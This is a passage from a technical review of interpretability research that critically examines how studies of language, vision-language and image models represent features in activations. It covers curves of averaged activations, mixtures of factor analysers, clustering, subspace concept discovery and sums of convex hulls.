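They took varied prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the layer 2 activations of all tokens with that count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance.

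The 95% refers to the averages, so it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary activation represents the character count. In the constructed weekday example, the weekday group accounts for only 4% of the variance in single activations, but averaging 475 contexts per day would raise its share to 95%.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the count from individual activations after layer 1, with a typical error of 5 characters. The count is clearly present, but activations for neighbouring counts overlap, which the smooth curve of averages does not show. Todd and colleagues measure this kind of scatter separately, as the root-mean-square distance between the activations and the average for their value. Reporting this distance beside the averages would show how visible a shape is in single activations.

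The count is a single number, but its group has about six dimensions. The averages for neighbouring counts point in similar directions. As counts get further apart, their averages first point partly away from each other, then become similar again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this pattern to fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions. They also found ten dictionary features that cover the curve formed by these averages, with about two active at a time. An analyst who treated each feature as a separate group would split one quantity into ten parts.

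Two experiments tested the six-dimensional subspace. In the first, setting the activations' components in the subspace to zero in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The second experiment subtracted the average activation for the true count from an activation and added the average for a different count. Making this change only within the subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

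*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* adds evidence from the training of a small transformer that learned to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the count subspace had no effect. Removing it did more and more damage as the curve formed, around the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

Besides the count, Gurnee and colleagues studied the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word. Near the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for these two quantities lay in almost perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers added each average for the space left to each average for word length, a flat boundary separated the sums where the word fit from those where it did not.

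These sums are built from averages, so they do not show on their own that real activations add up in this way. But when applied to real tokens, the boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the line breaks depends on both quantities, so a label for only one of them would not be enough to predict a break.

### What a ring or curve leaves open

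Activations at selected tokens can form a ring no matter how many other groups are active. Subtracting what the known features explain can reveal some of these groups, as it did with the circle of answers. Finding none is weaker evidence that they are absent, because the remainder may contain many groups that each vary only a little.

A ring also doesn't establish that the model uses the same plane for the same feature elsewhere. Because of interference, tokens unrelated to weekdays also have nonzero positions in the weekday plane. If 20 randomly oriented groups each contribute a vector of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions, the projection of their sum onto any given plane typically has a length of about 0.23, and a larger contribution could produce a stronger false reading. One can check directly by projecting ordinary tokens onto the plane and seeing which have large values. Gurnee and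 colleagues caution that a subspace found by PCA can be shared with other features, but they consider this less of a problem for the character count because its subspace is active so often.

Whether a shape is visible without averaging depends on what else the analyst held constant. Engels and colleagues found circles in individual activations at the token for the starting day, but their weekday questions differed only in the day and the number. A stricter test would fix the plane using one collection of texts, then measure how accurately the weekday can be identified from where single activations from other texts fall in that plane, without subtracting sentence means.

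## Observations on whole activation vectors in language models

Rings and curves of activations come from tokens that researchers chose for expressing a known feature. Describing activations from ordinary text is a harder test of the single-subspace model. Shafran and colleagues make the strongest case that the model can do this. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers to activations from two language models, and it assigns whole activations to regions. People can usually recognise a theme in a region and another in an activation's position inside it. It is less clear how much of each activation these two themes cover.

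### Centre, offset and weight

In symbols, with μₖ for the centre of region k and the ten columns of Wₖ for the directions of its subspace, an activation from the region has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

The ten coordinates in z are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and the noise ε has its own variance in each entry of the activation. The product Wₖz is the offset from the centre. Rotating the columns of Wₖ gives the same distribution of activations, so the data determine the subspace but not particular directions within it.

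To decompose an activation, the model first computes the probability Rₖ(x) that it came from region k. This depends on how common the region is and how well it fits the activation. The model then estimates the coordinates ẑₖ that the activation would have in each region, and combines the results:

x̂ = Σ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ).

This looks like the sum model, but the probabilities add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of alternative descriptions. In the sum model, every active group contributes in full.

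Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures, three for each of four layers (layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B). The three mixtures for each layer had about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. They trained each one on 100 million activations from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They ran k-means on 4 million activations to get starting centres, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The largest mixtures had about 3,000 activations per region on average.

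The regions depend partly on where training starts. When training started from randomly chosen activations, the fit was worse and the final centres were on average 144 units apart, compared with 108 when it started from k-means centres.

### Narrow and broad regions

Some regions are narrow and cover a single word or pattern. One region in Llama, for example, is centred on the word "National", and its offsets separate the contexts in which the word occurs. Moving along one direction makes words such as "League" and "Football" more likely to come next, while moving along another makes "Commission" and "Congress" more likely. Other regions are broad, such as one that covers genres of film and fiction, with directions for fantasy, television series and detective stories.

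Shafran and colleagues measured how common each type is by sampling regions from every mixture and having GPT-5-mini label each region from 25 typical contexts. On a test set of 29 regions, three human annotators agreed perfectly with each other and with GPT-5-mini. The labels for directions inside regions are less reliable. When annotators judged whether a direction tracked meaning or form, their average agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

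Increasing the number of regions made more of them narrow. This shifted the balance towards narrow regions in Gemma, but most regions in Llama were still broad even with 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. Under the sum model, the same result would mean that distances between activations depend most on the current word in Gemma and on the topic in Llama. Predicting the next word requires both kinds of information in either network, so a label that records only one is incomplete.

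Neighbouring regions often have related themes. In one neighbourhood, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions together cover emotions in general. Shafran and colleagues therefore suggest that a concept may correspond to a group of regions. This is a reasonable way to use the mixture, but it means that one region's label may not identify a whole feature, just as a cluster for one combination of weekday and month did not in the constructed data.

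### Two readable parts against many

The most striking comparison with sparse autoencoders concerns how much of a decomposition people can interpret. Shafran and colleagues write the reconstructed activation as a sum of parts, x̂ = Σ vᵢ, and calculate

interpretable fraction = (total length of the interpretable parts) / (total length of all parts).

The mixture uses two parts, the centre and the offset, while an SAE uses one for every active latent. On 50 activations for each method, the mixture scored 0.96 on average and the SAEs scored 0.29.

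The test for an SAE latent differed from the test for the mixture's offset. For a latent, a language model judged whether the latent's existing description in the public database Neuronpedia related to the token's context, so a poor description could make a meaningful latent fail. For an offset, human annotators looked at the ten activations in the region with the most similar coordinates and the ten with the most different coordinates. They marked the whole offset as interpretable if the activation and the similar examples shared at least one concept that was absent or much weaker in the different examples, regardless of what else the offset contained.

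The first constructed example, with its weekday, month and time-of-day vectors of lengths 3, 2 and 1, shows how this can affect the score. Suppose a mixture has one region per weekday. Each region's centre represents the weekday, and the offset, of length √5, combines the month and the time. An annotator who notices that the most similar points share a month would mark the offset as interpretable, giving the mixture a perfect score of 1. A dictionary with a separate part for each contribution would score 5/6, or 0.83, if the time of day had a bad description. The mixture would score higher even though neither annotator had identified the time of day.

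The score is also coarse because, with only two parts, it can take just four values for any activation, depending on which parts pass. If the reported spread of 0.2 around a mean of 0.96 is a standard deviation, then nearly all activations scored 1 and a few scored close to 0. For example, 48 scores of 1 and two of 0 would produce both numbers.

The result shows that the mixture gives short descriptions in which both parts usually make sense, which is useful for finding out what an activation is mainly about. The 0.29 also reflects a problem with SAEs, since an explanation with dozens of parts is of little use if most of them have no recognisable connection to the text. But these scores do not establish that the activation has only two parts, or that the mixture describes 96% of it, because they ignore anything missing from the reconstruction.

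### What the reconstruction leaves out

Shafran and colleagues measured the missing part on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The table gives the mean squared error per entry of the activation. Activations differ in scale between layers, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | k-means, 32,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
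| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

According to the text accompanying these results, SAEs have the lower error in all settings, but the largest mixture has slightly lower error at layer 18 of Gemma, and every mixture has much lower error at layer 8 of Llama. At that layer, even k-means with 1,000 clusters has an error of 0.007, less than a third of the SAE's. A gap this large may be due more to the SAE at layer 8 than to the use of regions.

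A mixture with 1,000 regions does about as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters, or better, so letting activations vary in ten directions around each centre helps at least as much as having 32 times as many centres. Compared with k-means with the same number of clusters, the mixtures reduce the error by only 25% to 32%, leaving aside layer 8 of Llama, where the rounded figures are too coarse for this comparison. The region label and offset therefore still leave out roughly 70% of the squared variation that the k-means centres miss.

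Adding regions recovers little of the missing variation. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 regions reduces the error by 27% and 18% in the two layers of Gemma, and by 30% in layer 22 of Llama. Data that fit the sum model would behave this way, because there are far too many combinations of groups for each to have its own region. But the same slow improvement could occur if activations lay on curved surfaces or if each region needed more than ten dimensions. The errors also don't measure how much of the missing variation the network uses, and some of it may be noise.

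Another limitation that Shafran and colleagues mention is that the mixture still assigns an activation unlike anything in the training text to the nearest region, even if no region fits it well. An unusual combination of familiar features would not in itself be a problem under the sum model, because each feature could be recognised separately, but the mixture needs a region that suits the combination.

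Their interpretability test treats each activation as one centre plus one offset, which is a good approximation only when one region has nearly all the probability. They do not report how often this happens. But even a probability close to one would not be evidence for the single-subspace model. When two regions are equally common, one gets 99.9% of the probability if its log-likelihood is about 7 higher. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so an average difference of 0.003 per entry is enough. In the constructed example, three groups are active in every point, yet a mixture with one region per weekday would also assign each point to its weekday with near certainty if there were little noise.

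### What the region holds and what the offset holds

Causal tests better indicate where the mixture represents different kinds of information. Shafran and colleagues used MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate a variable inside a network. Each method selects the parts of an activation that should represent the variable, and the benchmark checks whether changing only those parts changes the network's answers in the expected way.

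Three of the variables are the continent, language and country of a named city. The fourth is a pointer to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question's list of options. For the mixture, a learned mask selected from the identity of the activation's region and its coordinates within that region. The table gives percentage accuracies for Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that uses labelled examples to find a subspace for the variable.

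| Variable | SAE | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Answer pointer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on all four variables, both here and on Llama-3.1-8B. On the continent of a city, it even narrowly beat DAS in both models. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts instead of using the ones trained on the Pile, with 25 or 50 regions for the cities and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice questions. The SAEs had been trained on general text, so the comparison favours the mixture. The mixture's results also concern a selected set of tokens, as with the weekday rings.

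Using only the centres, without the offsets, hardly changes accuracy for the three attributes of cities but lowers it from 80% to 39% for the pointer. Shafran and colleagues conclude that regions capture the attributes, while finer-grained variables such as the pointer require variation within a region.

A more specific explanation is that the pointer differs from a city's attributes mainly because it varies independently of whatever determines the region, not because it is finer-grained. A city's name fixes its continent, main language and country. Activations at "Lyon" will always go with Europe, French and France, so a region that collects similar cities can represent all three attributes at once. But the same words can appear in a question whose correct answer is first, second or last. If regions mainly follow the wording, the pointer will vary within each region, and no region label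 can record it. A second active group in the sum model would also vary independently in this way.

A further experiment compared the mixture with a single factor analyser, which has one subspace for all activations. With as many dimensions as one region of the mixture, the single analyser matched the mixture on the city attributes, so the good results on cities are not evidence that activations need many regions. On the pointer, the single analyser reached only 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as support for using local subspaces.

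But other methods without regions did well on the pointer. PCA, which uses the same directions everywhere, reached 77.9% in Gemma, close to the mixture's 80.2%, and beat the mixture in Llama, 74.3% to 70.5%. DAS reached about 92% in both models. The single factor analyser may have failed because the pointer accounts for too little variance to appear among the 25 or 50 strongest factors. Separating the activations into regions first removes other sources of variation, much as subtracting each sentence's mean made the weekday ring easier to see.

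Shafran and colleagues could fairly reply that their model does not limit each activation to one feature, because an offset has ten coordinates and can represent several things at once. In the region for "National", for example, an activation's offset could reflect both the kind of institution and the style of the text. The single-subspace model also allows this, since a subspace can contain many features. The objection to one label per activation is therefore stronger against the region label alone than against the label and offset together.

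However, the mixture has to learn an offset direction again for every region that needs it, as with the plane of months in the constructed data. Some qualitative evidence suggests that different regions need the same directions. Shafran and colleagues found that adding an offset direction often promoted the expected narrower concept even when the activation was outside that direction's region. A systematic comparison of the subspaces of different regions would be more informative. If many of them contain nearly the same directions, a sum model would describe the activations more compactly.

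### Why regions steer well

Researchers can also use a region to change what a network writes. This is called steering. Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a region's centre by replacing x with

(1 − α)x + αμₖ,

where α sets the strength of the change. Starting from the prompt "I think that", they tried 15 strengths and generated eight continuations for each. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the region's theme and how fluent it was. The final score combined the two ratings at the best strength. For comparison, the researchers steered with SAE latents by adding a multiple of the latent's direction, the standard method.

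Across 250 randomly chosen centres or latents per layer, the mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of the SAEs in Gemma and about one third higher overall in Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. The mixtures scored higher because their text expressed the theme more clearly, though it was usually slightly less fluent. Each method was tested on themes from its own descriptions, so part of the difference may reflect how easy those themes were to recognise in a short text.

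Steering of this kind shows that the centre has a causal effect, but it does not isolate one feature. A centre is an average over many activations, so it contains whatever they have in common, which might include a topic, a typical grammatical role and a writing style. Moving an activation halfway towards the centre pushes the text towards the theme with all of these shared features at once. It also halves every contribution that the centre lacks, including those that compete with the theme. By contrast, steering with an SAE latent changes the activation along only one direction.

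An ablation on 100 items in layer 18 of Gemma fits this explanation. When Shafran and colleagues added the centre to the activation instead of moving towards it, the mean score for the largest mixture fell from 0.24 to 0.12. They attribute the drop to centres being absolute positions in activation space. It may also be partly because adding a vector doesn't remove the original activation.

### Readable clusters from plain k-means

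Regions can be interpreted without a probabilistic model. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* proposes interpreting an activation by listing the examples closest to it, without dividing it into features. In a small transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, these neighbours show where the network selects digits and where it accounts for carrying. The method works on the outputs of individual attention heads as well as on later stages. A head's output is easier to interpret than a whole activation because it is only one of the contributions to that activation.

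In an informal experiment, recursive k-means also gave readable clusters in a much larger network, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It divided layer 20 activations from 50,000 documents into 64 clusters, then split each cluster in two, five times over, to give 2,048. The activations were centred and scaled to the same length, so only their directions mattered. Even the first 64 clusters had recognisable themes, such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. One cluster of nouns later split into physical things and social or abstract ones. Not every split made sense. One divided a cluster of verbs but put "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

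A language model acting as judge then saw two sets of 20 text excerpts, one from a single cluster and the other a decoy with one excerpt from each of 20 different clusters. The judge identified the real cluster about 97% of the time over 500 trials, and was nearly as accurate with 64 clusters as with 2,048. For the latents of an SAE, it succeeded only about 79% of the time. But with 64 clusters, the excerpts for each cluster were the 20 closest to its centre out of roughly 161,000, while an average latent had only about 39 to choose from, so the judge saw very typical members of each cluster but many weak examples of each latent.

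The selection also matters because, under the sum model, an activation lies close to its cluster's centre when its other contributions are near the cluster's average. The closest excerpts are therefore those in which other features least obscure the theme. A random member of the cluster might have a strong additional feature that none of the top 20 examples shows.

Even a perfect score on random members would not show that the label describes everything in an activation. In the constructed example, a judge could always distinguish 20 Tuesdays from a mixture of weekdays. If k-means had grouped the same points by month, the judge could distinguish 20 Januaries from a mixture of months just as easily. Both clusterings would pass, although neither would capture both the weekday and the month. The test measures whether members of a cluster have something in common, but not how much they differ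 in other ways.

Labels are also limited in how much they can record. A label chosen from 2,048 carries at most 11 bits of information, and one chosen from 32,000 carries about 15. In the earlier example with 20 of 4,096 groups active, listing the active groups takes about 179 bits if all combinations are equally likely, not counting their values. Real features are correlated, so the true number would be lower, but a 15-bit label could still identify only a small part of such an activation. The coordinates of an offset can add more information.

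Qwen's activations for the word "in" show the same thing on real text. They fall into several clusters, including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence. These clusters mix the identity of the word with grammar, topic and position. A sum model could have one feature for the word and separate features for medical text and the start of a sentence, which it could also use for other words.

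Replacing activations with cluster centres also changed what Qwen wrote. One prompt was a line of Java code ending in "import java". The experiment replaced the last activation with a vector at the same distance from the overall mean, but in the direction of the centre of a cluster for the token "org". Qwen then named a package under "org" instead of "java". In another case, a centre for full stops made Qwen start a new sentence in the middle of an old one. These examples show that a centre can control the next few words, but the replacement could have lost other information without this being noticeable, because attention can still retrieve information from the earlier tokens, which the replacement leaves unchanged.

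*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses results from this kind of clustering to raise the separate question of how much of the structure that SAEs find is already present in the geometry of the activations. It suggests that an SAE's encoder in some sense learns clusters too. The comparison has some merit, since the tokens that activate a latent form a set that can be inspected like a cluster, but a token can belong to many of these sets at once. If both methods found similar themes, that would show that the themes are not artefacts of SAE training, but it would not show that each token has only one theme.

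### Images and text in the same space

In vision-language models, it is easy to check whether each activation came from an image or from text. These models divide an image into patches and process the patches alongside text tokens in the same activation space. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of factor analysers to two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 8,192 regions with ten dimensions each. They sampled equal numbers of patches and text tokens from captioned images, and called a region mixed if neither type made up at least 80% of its activations.

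| Network | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 8, 16, 29) | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (layers 9, 18, 27) | 464 | 61 | 128 |

The number of mixed regions changes differently in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. Kachko and colleagues connect this to the networks' designs: LLaVA inserts image information only at the input, while Qwen3-VL also injects it into several early layers. The pattern in both networks persisted when they changed the 80% threshold, and LLaVA's also persisted when they changed the number of regions or their dimensions. Some mixed regions have a clear common subject. For example, one in LLaVA contains pictures of rockets and text about launches, and one in Qwen3-VL contains pictures of polar bears and text about them.

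Even at the highest count, more than 94% of regions consist mainly of images or mainly of text. The clusters thus usually separate images from text before they separate subjects, and a subject that occurs in both will tend to have at least two regions. In the sum model, this would happen if the difference between image and text contributed more to distances than the subject did, just as weekday differences can produce clusters that hide the month. The counts alone can't rule out that the network represents the subject in unrelated ways in images and text.

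In the first of two further tests for common content, Kachko and colleagues steered one type of activation towards a region dominated by the other. At layer 8 of LLaVA, which has no mixed regions, moving image patches towards text regions gave a median score of 1.24 out of 2, and moving them towards image regions gave 1.31. An SAE designed for vision-language models, using its own concepts, scored 0.23 on the image-region version of the task. In a human evaluation of 80 outputs across several settings, the median score was 1.64 for the mixtures, 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt and 0.31 for the SAE.

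Steering image activations towards text regions worked, which suggests that later layers can use a text-like activation at an image position. This does not show that the original image and text activations shared a subspace for the concept, because the intervention moves the image activation towards the text region. Steering was much less reliable in late layers, where changing only the image positions mostly failed, perhaps because the network had already moved the visual information elsewhere.

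The other experiment matched items across the two forms without changing any activations. For 1,000 kinds of object, Kachko and colleagues compared a photograph, an image of the object's written name, and the name as ordinary text. They described each item by the probability of each region and the item's coordinates within each region, averaged over the relevant positions. At layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, matching photographs to images of the written names was correct 48.6% of the time with this description, compared with 14.9% with raw activations and 0.1% by guessing. In several comparisons at middle layers, the mixture's description gave the correct match more than 27% of the time, while raw activations did so less than 1% of the time.

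These matches are evidence that photographs and words have related positions, even in layers with few mixed regions. They use the full list of probabilities and coordinates, so they do not show that one region label would be enough to find the relation, or that regions are necessary to find it. A large vector common to all image activations, or to all text activations, could make raw activations hard to compare. Subtracting each modality's average activation before matching would test this, but the comparison did not include that baseline.

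## Subspace clustering and sums in image models

Vielhaben and colleagues applied sparse subspace clustering to the hidden layers of image classifiers several years before anyone fitted mixtures of regions to language models. They gave each image position one label to find concepts, but later described each position as a sum over all the concepts. More recent work on an image transformer uses sums from the start and proposes that each term comes from a bounded region instead of a subspace.

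### Clustering the positions of a convolutional network

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of vectors, for example 14 × 14, each describing the area around one position. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, used these vectors as data points and defined a concept as a low-dimensional subspace. Earlier methods had represented each concept by a single direction, which they considered too narrow for something as varied as a basketball shirt. Their method works as follows:

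1. Choose a set of images, such as those of one class, and sample vectors from their positions.
2. Write each vector as a sparse combination of the others, using a variant of self-expression that can handle large samples.
3. Discard as outliers the vectors with the largest total of absolute coefficients, and fit the rest again.
4. Divide the resulting graph by spectral clustering.
5. Run PCA on each cluster and keep as many components as an estimate of its dimension suggests. These components span the concept's subspace.

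In a new image, a position counts as showing a concept if the angle between its vector and the concept's subspace is within a threshold, the median angle among the cluster's members. A position can therefore show several concepts or none, although each vector had at most one label during discovery.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested VGG16 and ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, and another ResNet50 on faces. Most runs used five concepts. For basketball images, VGG16 had concepts for shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor or walls. PCA on the same vectors did not find the ball and needed separate directions for different shirts. For police vans, both networks had concepts for the tyres and the street, but only ResNet50 had one for the emergency lights.

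Vielhaben and colleagues provide the best evidence that these clusters can correspond to groups. They ran the method separately on four classes of vehicle and found similar subspaces for wheels. A wheel subspace from one class could also be used to locate wheels in images of the others. A feature with its own group should reappear in this way, whatever else is in the image.

The faces are harder to interpret. Images of men and images of women each produced a nose concept. The angle to the men's nose concept averaged 0.99 times the threshold in images of men and 1.05 times the threshold in images of women, so the concept counted as active only for men. Vielhaben and colleagues regard this as a subtle difference that ordinary heatmaps would miss. But a sum model could also explain this with one group for noses and another for the difference between men and women. The clusters would then be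 combinations, like "Tuesday in January".

### One label for discovery, a sum for explanation

Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which Vielhaben and colleagues published in 2023, finds subspaces in the same way but then divides every vector φ among all n of them:

φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φⁿ + φ^⊥.

Each φˡ lies in the subspace of concept l, and φ^⊥ is a remainder perpendicular to all the concept subspaces. The length of φˡ measures how strongly the position shows concept l. The method uses the single-subspace model to find the concepts and a sum model to describe vectors with them. A vector usually has a nonzero component in every subspace, so this sum model has no small active set.

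MCD also explains a network's classifications. At the last hidden layer, the network averages the vectors over all positions and takes the inner product of the average with a weight vector for each class. Both steps are linear, so the class score, apart from a constant, is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. This would also be true for randomly chosen subspaces, provided that each vector had a unique decomposition.

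Averaging partly reconciles the two models. If every position showed just one concept, such as a wheel or a window, one label would be enough for each position, but the average over the image would still be a sum of contributions from several concepts. MCD also decomposes the individual positions.

To decide how many concepts a class needs, Vielhaben and colleagues defined a completeness score,

η = 1 − ‖w^⊥‖²/‖w‖²,

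where w^⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the concepts. They chose enough concepts to reach η = 0.5 for each of ten ImageNet classes in ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 with a newer training procedure. The table gives averages over the classes. The total dimension is the product of the first two columns, so it is only approximate for the first two methods.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimension |
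|---|---|---|---|
| MCD with sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 |
| PCA, one direction per concept | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as their method. Their five concepts have recognisable maps and are easier to study than PCA's 147 directions. But their method uses fewer concepts because each one has more dimensions, and PCA uses fewer dimensions in total. They recognise that larger concepts can reduce the count artificially, so they also compared the angles between subspaces and inspected the images. K-means produced fewer concepts, but these were too broad to tell apart easily.

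The vectors in this layer have 2,048 entries, so a random subspace of 212 dimensions would contain about 10% of the squared length of w. A score of 50% is well above chance. However, η depends only on the space that the concepts span together. Dividing that space into different concepts would leave η unchanged, so a high score does not show that clustering found the right subspaces.

The score also depends strongly on training. With five concepts for station wagons, it was 0.89 in the original ResNet50 but 0.49 in ResNet50v2, which has the same architecture. Averaged across the ten classes, the score with 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 was lower than with three in the original.

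In a further test, Vielhaben and colleagues painted over the regions of an image that showed the most relevant concepts and measured how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with the concepts from sparse subspace clustering than with those from k-means. For this test, they assigned each position to the concept with the strongest activation, so each position again had one label.

### What the first step can distort

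If a cluster's subspace combines several groups, the later decomposition cannot separate them. Suppose a network represents car parts and colours in separate groups, and the clusters follow the parts. Doors come in many colours, so the door cluster's subspace includes the colour directions, as does the wheel cluster's. The activation for a red door can then be split between the two subspaces in many ways, because both contain its colour component.

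Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD's assumption of non-intersecting subspaces never failed in their experiments. But subspaces estimated from noisy data almost never intersect exactly, even if the true ones do. Suppose the estimated colour directions in the door and wheel subspaces differ by 3 degrees, and the door's vector has a colour contribution of length 1. An error of length 0.05 in the direction that separates the two estimates is enough to move about 95% of the colour into the wheel concept. The parts would still add up exactly to the original vector, but the concept map would wrongly show the wheel concept on the door.

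The reported angles don't rule out this possibility. For the concepts from sparse subspace clustering, the average distance between two subspaces corresponds to a root-mean-square angle of 68 degrees. Two subspaces would be this far apart if all their principal angles were 68 degrees, or if they shared 43% of their directions and were perpendicular in the rest. The smallest principal angles would show which case is closer to the truth.

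A unique decomposition also requires the subspaces to be independent, which is a stronger condition than each pair meeting only at the origin. Three different lines through the origin can lie in one plane, for example, and a point in that plane can then be written as a sum of points on the lines in infinitely many ways. The dimensions of independent subspaces cannot add up to more than 2,048, so at 44 dimensions each there is room for only 46 concepts. MCD therefore cannot represent superposition, although this matters less when an analyst wants only five concepts for one class.

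Removing outliers may introduce another bias. Vectors with rare combinations of features tend to need large coefficients, so they are among the most likely to be removed. But these vectors would help most to separate features that usually occur together.

Subtracting one concept and clustering what remains, as with the months after the weekdays, would test for missed groups, and so would comparing concepts from different classes, as in the wheel experiment. The successor to MCD, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025), aims instead to make the concepts easier for people to understand. It keeps the completeness relation, and its human-subject studies found its explanations more precise and reliable than those of existing methods. But it bases the number of clusters for each class on the average number of segments that a segmentation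 tool finds in that class's images. This suits concepts that are parts of objects better than properties such as colour or lighting, which several segments can share.

### Does an image patch have one active concept?

Clustering would cause little distortion if most positions had only one active concept. This is more plausible for images than for text, where each activation has to help predict the next word. A small patch of a photograph often shows a single surface, and a classifier that averages over positions does not need the vector at a car's wheel to describe the car's windows.

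But even a plain surface has a colour, a texture and a position, and the network can add information from elsewhere in the image. Sparse autoencoders trained on image transformers do not suggest that patches are simpler than tokens. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 active latents per patch for CLIP-B/32, an image transformer, compared with 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 small, using autoencoders that explained similar shares of the variance.

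Patch size is one possible reason. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for text. If patch size is the reason, smaller patches would have fewer active features, though still far more than one. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that images may contain denser information, or that training methods developed for language may work less well on images. They leave the question open.

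The number of active latents also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on DINOv2, an image transformer trained without labels. They allowed an average of eight active latents per token, and the autoencoder still explained more than 88% of the variance. The version of DINOv2 they studied divides an image into 256 patches and adds five extra tokens. Because the networks, patches and autoencoders all differ, neither 8 nor 500 can be taken as the number of concepts in a patch.

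Three of DINOv2's latents were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Other latents, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts, were active only when a particular object was in the image, and then everywhere except on the object. When the researchers masked a rabbit, for example, the corresponding latent became inactive on the surrounding patches. The activation for a patch of grass beside a rabbit can therefore represent the grass, its position in the image and the presence of a rabbit elsewhere, and a single label would leave out at least two of these.

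### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel and colleagues began with the usual assumption that activations are sums of a few nearly orthogonal directions, but several observations fitted it poorly. Some dictionary directions formed tight clusters or were nearly opposite to each other. Within one image, the patch activations varied smoothly in a low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed the directions that encode position.

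They therefore propose a different kind of sum. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point that is the sum of one point from each. For example, the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a line segment perpendicular to it is a prism. Under the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, each term of an activation comes from a convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains a given list of points. With aᵢⱼ for the points that define hull i, called archetypes, an activation has the form

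x = Σ Σ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i in S.

The outer sum runs over the hulls in the active set S, a small subset of all the hulls, and the inner sum runs over each hull's archetypes. A patch on a rabbit might combine a mixture of animal archetypes with a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. If every hull were always active and each mixture put all its weight on one archetype, the model would be Ghahramani's cooperative vector quantizer. The main difference from the sum model is that each contribution stays within a bounded region instead of ranging over a whole subspace.

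### How attention produces sums of convex hulls

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis concerns attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a value vector vⱼ for every token. To update a token, it gives each value a softmax weight αⱼ and outputs the sum Σ αⱼvⱼ. Since the weights are positive and sum to one, this output is a weighted average of the values and lies in their convex hull.

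The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. Linear maps preserve weighted averages, so each result lies in the convex hull of that head's mapped values. The total lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls.

For example, suppose a layer has two heads in a plane. One head has mapped values (1, 0) and (3, 0), weighted equally, and the other has (0, 0) and (0, 2), weighted ¼ and ¾. The heads contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), so the layer outputs their sum, (2, 1.5). Changing the weights can move this output anywhere inside a rectangle, with each head controlling one coordinate. Labeling an output by its nearest corner would mix the two heads' contributions in a single cluster label.

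The derivation is sound, but the step from it to the hypothesis is less secure. The values are computed from the image being processed, so each image has its own hulls. The hypothesis, however, describes a whole layer with one fixed set of archetypes. Every head also contributes to every token, so the derivation does not explain why only a few hulls should be active. The network then adds the attention output to the token's previous activation and applies further nonlinear steps, and these operations may not preserve the hulls.

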